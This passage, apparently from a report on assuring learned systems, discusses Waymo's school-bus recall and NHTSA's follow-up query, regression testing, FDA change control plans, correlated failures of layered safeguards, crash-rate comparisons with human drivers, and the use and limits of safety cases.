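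Waymo said the update made its cars safer than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district replied that five more incidents occurred in November after Waymo announced the update. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because some could have involved cars that had not yet received it. Incidents in January are stronger evidence, because every car had the update by then.

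#### A violation with a different cause

In the best-documented violation after the update, a remote agent gave a Waymo car wrong information. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, the car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its system sent the agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

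This failure differs from the one in the recall because the car stopped as it should and a person then gave it the wrong answer. The November update may therefore have corrected the fault it was written for but left other ways for a car to pass a bus.

A narrow limit on operating hours would have prevented this violation. Austin's schools had asked Waymo to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off times, and on 24 November NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district repeated its request in January (Education Week, 2026). The car that passed the bus had no passengers, so keeping it parked for an hour would not have interrupted anyone's ride.

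#### The new query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the repair was adequate. It had found that most of the incidents reported in its earlier evaluation occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents or whether the repair failed.

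Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, because cameras on Austin's buses record the cars that pass them. But it does not prove that there were no violations, because a citation requires a camera, a report and a police decision, and schools were closed for part of that time.

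NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update is also hard to interpret. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, and almost 51 weeks between the update and the query. If the count covers both periods, and schools were closed for about ten weeks of the second, most incidents would fall after the update even with a three-quarters drop in their weekly rate. The update could therefore have greatly reduced the rate and still have been inadequate.

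Much of this remains unsettled because key numbers are missing. NHTSA's public summary withholds the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny, and nobody has published how often the cars encountered stopped school buses. Without the number of encounters, a drop in violations could mean better software or fewer cars near schools. The public counts also measure different things. Waymo counts only the 12 citations it traced to the fault, while Austin had documented 19 incidents by late November and 23 by late January.

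### Why a repair can break something else

The school-bus fault came from an update. Updating a learned component can change behavior that the update was not meant to affect. In a network, many of the same weights affect every output, so retraining it on cyclists can change how it responds to pedestrians. An engineer updating an ordinary program can often change only the lines that handle one case.

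Retraining can introduce new errors even when it improves average accuracy. When Bloomfield and colleagues retrained their network-traffic classifier, its accuracy rose, but their figures imply roughly one new error for every four removed.

A change can also cause problems in a part of the system that nobody changed. Waymo's cars already had features for making way for buses, but the new predictions triggered them in the wrong situation. A test of the predictions alone might have shown an improvement, because the danger came from how the rest of the software used them.

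Regression testing is the usual answer. Engineers keep a library of situations the system has handled correctly, add each failure once they have fixed it, and run every proposed version on the whole library. They then look for cases the system used to handle correctly but now gets wrong, even if average performance has improved, and block the release if any of those cases is dangerous.

The library has to be large and varied. If an update makes a car pass 1% of stopped school buses, engineers need about 300 different bus scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The test also needs a simulation in which other road users respond to the car, because a bus in a replayed recording cannot react when the new software makes the car move differently. Engineers who repeatedly adjust a network until it passes the same library may fit it to those cases, so they also need scenarios they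 have not used for tuning.

Staged release gives another chance to find a fault before it reaches the whole fleet. Suppose an update makes a car pass one stopped bus in 1,000, and each car meets one such bus a day. A hundred cars with the update would produce one violation every ten days on average, and a two-week trial would have a 25% chance of producing none. After release to 3,000 cars, the fleet would produce three violations a day. Waymo's August software took several weeks to reach most of the fleet, yet the first known violation came after it had done so, which means either that the early cars committed no violations or that nobody noticed them.

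### Planned updates to medical devices

NHTSA generally learns of a faulty update after it is on the road. A medical device manufacturer normally needs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a change before releasing it, if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A learned device could therefore need a new review each time the manufacturer retrains it.

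In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a series of changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, their expected benefits and risks, and the method for making them, including the data, retraining, performance tests and how updates reach users.

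For example, a manufacturer of software that detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan might require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one in a fixed set of test scans from each type of scanner. If the new version fails this test, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours as well, may need a new application to the regulator.

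Setting the pass mark in advance prevents a manufacturer from lowering it after seeing the results, but it does not ensure that the tests cover the right things. Waymo's August update, for example, could have passed under a plan that measured only how well the software predicted other road users.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them (about 6%) had been recalled, in 182 recall events. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

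Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation, meaning tests of the device on patients or their data. Many AI-enabled devices reach the American market because they are similar enough to an existing device, a route that often requires no clinical trial. The finding supports testing before release, since a good trial has some chance of catching errors that would otherwise appear within months.

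The link does not prove that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recall events. Their products may be in wider use, which gives faults more chances to appear. Some recalls may also concern a cable or an ordinary program in a scanner that includes a learned feature. The FDA authorised many of the devices only recently, so late recalls have not had time to happen, which raises the share that came early.

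A device that has never been recalled may still work badly. Children on a school bus can see a car drive past, and the bus's cameras can record it. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the patient may be diagnosed months later at another hospital, and possibly nobody will trace the delay back to the scan. A manufacturer that checks its device's results against later diagnoses could therefore report more errors, and issue more recalls, than one that does not.

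## Safeguards in combination: crash records and safety cases

When an operating limit or a software repair fails, other safeguards may still prevent an accident. For example, a robotaxi that strays into a closed lane can detect the workers there and brake. Developers therefore combine several imperfect safeguards, and the car's safety depends largely on how often a single cause makes them all fail.

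### Do protections multiply?

Suppose a car has three layers of protection against hitting something: a main detector, a lidar-based safety layer, and an emergency brake with its own radar. Each layer misses one hazard in 100. If the layers fail independently, all three miss the same hazard only once in a million times. Now suppose that in a tenth of the main detector's misses, whatever caused the miss also defeats the other two layers. The chance becomes

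0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. The car is a thousand times worse at avoiding hazards, although each layer could still catch about 99% of them in its own tests.

In general, let p, q and r be the shares of hazards that the detector, the safety layer and the brake miss, and let c be the share of the detector's misses in which a shared cause defeats everything else. Then

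P(all miss) = p × (c + (1 − c)qr)

When c is much larger than qr, improving the safety layer and the brake hardly helps. The table shows the effect of several changes to the example car.

| Change | Chance that every layer misses a hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Safety layer and brake miss ten times fewer hazards, except when the shared cause is present | 1 in 1,000 |
| A fourth layer that the shared cause also defeats | 1 in 1,000 |
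| Half as many misses with a shared cause | 1 in 2,000 |
| A fourth layer that misses 1 hazard in 100 and is immune to the shared cause | 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers can estimate c by checking what the other layers did each time the detector missed a hazard. By the rule of three, 30 misses without a shared failure show that c is below a tenth. To keep the contribution of shared causes below one in a million, c has to be below one in 10,000, and showing that takes 30,000 such misses. It takes three million hazards to produce that many misses, the same number a direct test of the whole car would need. Multiplying the layers' miss rates therefore reduces testing only if engineers have some other reason to rule out shared causes.

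### What different kinds of layer can share

Two networks that look at the same images tend to make errors on the same ones. Different kinds of safeguards can also share a weakness, such as dependence on the same sensor data. In the Cruise accident, avoiding the pedestrian and choosing a manoeuvre after the collision were separate functions, but both relied on the same failing object tracking.

Layers can also fail together if they rely on the same map. A car may use its stored map both to plan a path and to check that it is inside its operating limits, and a remote agent may look at the same map when giving advice. If roadworks have moved a lane since the last survey, the path, the check and the advice can all be wrong.

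A mistaken requirement is harder to find because every layer can implement it correctly. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside marked crossings. A monitor and tests written from the same assumption would also have left out the pedestrian in Tempe. Aviation provides some evidence that such mistakes matter more than coding errors. Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at SRI International, told a workshop that faulty software requirements had caused several aircraft incidents, while implementation errors had caused none.

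One event can also create a hazard and disable the safeguard against it. The San Francisco blackout left many robotaxis facing dark traffic signals at once, and their requests for help overwhelmed the remote staff.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Crash records measure how the whole car performs, so they don't require an estimate of each shared cause. Waymo has the largest such record in the United States. Its September 2026 update reports 271.3 million miles through June with nobody in the driver's seat, and compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the table were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

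| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. The data on human crashes come from police records for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. It does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

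The 95% reduction is based on only three serious crashes, so chance alone makes it somewhat uncertain. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of 85% to 99%, if the figure for human drivers is right.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 compared with 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 compared with 169). Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. A robotaxi's safeguards can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

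### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or no real crash took place, which left 736 crashes with usable descriptions.

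Companies have to report much smaller crashes than people normally report to the police. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. These judgements are subjective but fit the available records, which show police involvement in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no".

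Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period. Their crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. The table's range for all cities comes from the study, and the ranges for single cities are calculated from the study's crash counts.

| City | Driverless miles | Crashes | Difference from human drivers | 95% range |
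|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 4% more | 87% fewer to 270% more |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 68% fewer | 60% to 75% fewer |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so it provides almost no information. The overall figure is much more reliable. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there still gives a reduction of 67%, so where Waymo drove most does not explain the result. Injury crashes were 81% less common, close to Waymo's own figure.

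#### Why the choice of benchmark matters

Despite the close agreement on injuries, the benchmarks for human drivers in San Francisco differ widely. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the institute's is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which would raise the institute's figure to about 1.87. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the institute's benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use.

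Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark and about 64% below the institute's corrected one. Waymo's benchmark probably represents the streets its cars drive on better, but it also depends on more modelling. The cars had a lower injury crash rate than either benchmark, so the uncertainty is about how large the reduction is.

Both studies compare Waymo with an average across human drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below that average does not by itself make a driverless fleet safe. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to meet, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

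### What the federal crash reports can support

Most other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in this way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead examines what share of crashes each type makes up. This doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. However, it cannot show whether a fleet is safe, because a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

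Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into standard types, then compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. However he defined a reportable crash, two types made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones: crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share) and single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). The finding on turns is the weaker of the two because it depends partly on the language model's sorting. A check that used only the recorded vehicle movements did not confirm it in every version of the analysis.

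In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This is good evidence that driverless cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead, unless the ratio is low because they often brake so abruptly that others hit them.

Jang also found several traps in the data:

- **Towing.** Companies often tow a robotaxi that cannot continue by itself, even after a light bump. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared ten times as common as among human drivers. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained among the serious ones.
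- **Labels.** Waymo reports "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise reported a remote operator. An analyst who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company.
- **Empty cars.** Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.
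- **Missing facts.** Companies write the descriptions themselves. In 18% of the crashes with a recorded airbag deployment, the description did not mention anything that would make the crash reportable.

Empty cars also affect the comparisons of injury rates. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars had nobody inside. Putting fewer people in danger is a benefit, but it does not show that the car's safeguards work. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

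### Which safeguard earned the result

A low crash rate could come from good perception, cautious speeds, strict operating limits or a backup that rarely has to act. Engineers separate these effects with ablation studies, in which they remove one part at a time and measure how much worse the system performs. In the test of three runway monitors, for example, the share of errors caught fell by 11 to 13 percentage points when any one monitor was removed, although each caught at least 20% of errors by itself.

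Switching off a working emergency brake on a public road to measure its value would endanger people. Simulation is safer, but its results depend on which hazards the engineers simulate. Another option is shadow mode, in which a component runs in the car without controlling it. Herd and colleagues describe using the outputs of such a component as harmless test results. An operator could record which layers would have responded to each hazard and use those records to estimate how often a shared cause defeats them all, though someone would still have to identify the hazards that every layer missed.

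Waymo's crash comparison cannot provide this breakdown. It also mostly pools data from every software and hardware version the company has used, so it does not separate the latest release from earlier ones.

### Deaths and fleet-wide failures

The records contain little information about deaths. At the human rate in the institute's data, drivers would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in three chance of having none, so the absence of fatal crashes in the study is weak evidence that the fleet is safer.

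Over 271 million miles, the same rate gives about six fatal crashes. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result and does not publish deaths as a separate category. With numbers this small, a few unusual cases can change the result. In August 2026, for example, a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

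An average crash rate is also a poor guide to failures that affect the whole fleet. Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, but thousands of robotaxis can run the same software. Waymo's record implies 55 fewer serious crashes than expected. A single faulty update that caused 60 serious crashes in one evening would more than cancel that benefit, and the average crash rate of earlier versions would not predict it. Crash rates also exclude harm that doesn't involve a collision, such as delaying an ambulance.

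### Other companies, roads and fields

Teoh and colleagues say their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo expands later. Waymo's good record therefore provides no evidence that Cruise was safe, although both companies ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count in the study, but the researchers could not calculate a crash rate because they did not have its mileage.

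Both comparisons also exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars have entered closed lanes, and cover cities with little snow. Applying the result to an aircraft or an implant would be much more speculative, because those systems have different hazards and often cannot stop safely.

The reporting system may not keep up as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every company to report its mileage by month and location. This would take little effort, and missing mileage data is the main reason only one company has a measured crash rate.

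### How a safety case works

A crash record exists only after a system has entered service. To justify releasing it, developers can write a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that the risk from a system is acceptable for a particular use. It has four parts, which might look like this for the car with three layers:

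- **Objective:** the car misses no more than one hazard in 100,000.
- **Argument:** three layers protect the car, each misses no more than one hazard in 100, and shared causes are rare enough for the combination to meet the objective.
- **Evidence:** tests of each layer, an analysis of the sensors and maps they share, and a record of what the other layers did when one of them missed something.
- **Scope:** this software version, on mapped streets, without snow.

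A safety case differs from following a standard mainly because it makes the argument explicit. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, explains that standards essentially specify only the evidence developers must produce. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and Rushby notes that it does not document the reasoning behind them. A developer can meet such objectives without explaining why three layers should fail separately. In a safety case, that assumption is part of the argument, so a reviewer can challenge it.

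In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a defeater is a reason to doubt the argument. In the example, a reviewer might point out that the lidar layer and the emergency brake both get the car's speed from the same wheel sensor. The developer would then have to show that faults in this sensor are rare enough, add another source of speed data, or weaken the claim.

Herd and colleagues report that complete statistical evidence for an entire system is typically neither available nor required in industry. Safety cases instead combine figures for some components with reasoned judgement about the rest. The weakness of this approach is that shared causes of failure, which can matter more than any measured failure rate, are among the hardest things to measure.

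Several researchers have proposed formulas for calculating overall confidence in a safety case. Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 of these proposals and got implausible results from all of them by slightly changing the inventors' own examples. He thinks the formulas fail because they treat the case as a collection of evidence, without accounting for the logic that connects it. Readers should therefore not rely much on a figure such as "97% confidence" without the argument behind it.

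### Standards and guidance

Several documents explain how developers should justify a learned component or a system that contains one. They differ in how much they rely on a safety case.

| Document | Field | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Any autonomous system | A safety argument for the learned component, built in six stages from its safety role to its deployment | Guidance from the University of York, published in 2021 |
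| UL 4600 | Vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision | A safety case for the whole product, covering a long list of hazards and common mistakes | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | An argument that AI components do not create unreasonable risk | Published in 2024 in an interim form that can later become a full standard |
| EASA guidance and ED-324 | Aviation | Objectives for training data, the learning process and the finished model | EASA has issued guidance in stages since 2021; ED-324 is still under development |

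AMLAS and UL 4600 complement each other. A developer could use AMLAS to argue that a pedestrian detector meets its requirements, and UL 4600 to argue that the car is safe even when the detector fails. Neither sets a maximum crash rate, so two companies can follow the same document and build cars that differ greatly in safety.

Healthcare also uses safety cases. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes two British standards for health information technology, DCB 0129 and DCB 0160, that require a clinical safety case. The safety case must explain why a product is acceptably safe in a particular clinical setting, so evidence from one hospital's emergency department may not be enough for an ambulance service.

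### Does writing a safety case improve safety?

Britain has long required safety cases in the nuclear, defence and rail industries, but researchers have hardly tested their effect. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for the method's value as poor. The main study of its effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but the years they have invested in them may bias their judgment.

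A fair test of safety cases would be difficult to arrange. Habli and colleagues point out that few companies would pay to assure the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that industries write safety cases in very different ways, so researchers cannot easily separate the effect of the document from that of the organisation's culture. A company's carefulness may explain both its good safety cases and its low number of accidents.

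Rushby describes a good record for aviation software that came from following standards, which shows that software can be reliable without a safety case. But those standards depend on detailed requirements and readable code, which learned components lack, so the aviation record is weaker evidence against using safety cases for learned components.

One of the better studies, *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023), followed nine sites in British hospitals where clinical teams wrote safety cases for tasks such as prescribing drugs or handing over patients. The researchers did 143 interviews and analysed 13 finished cases. The typical case listed 22 hazards and seven measures to control them. Writing the cases helped staff find dangers they had overlooked, but they lacked the power to fix many of these, and even the hospital board could not fix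 some.

Some teams then used their safety case to ask managers for money and support, rather than to show that the risks were already low. That may have been more useful than a confident claim of safety. The published analysis covers what people wrote and thought, not whether fewer patients were harmed. None of the tasks centred on a learned component. The analysis supports the modest claim that writing a safety case can expose hazards.

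### Confirmation bias

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, accept this as a credible objection. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Ethical Assurance* quotes the official review, which found that writing the safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

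*Assurance 2.0* recommends searching for defeaters throughout development and recording each one with its answer. It also proposes writing a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Outside reviewers help too, but they usually arrive late, when changing the design is expensive.

Published safety cases rarely include such doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of literature and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. The search yielded only six usable arguments, including some from the researchers' own work on small drones. Companies may record more doubts in private, but outsiders cannot check this.

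Data from service can expose an overconfident safety case even if nobody looked for defeaters when writing it. Suppose a case claims that only one hazard in a million gets past every layer, and the fleet meets 10,000 hazards a day. If the claim is true, the chance that at least one hazard gets past every layer in the first week is about 7%, and the chance that two or more do is about one in 400. If a second one does that week, the operator should look for a cause that the layers share.
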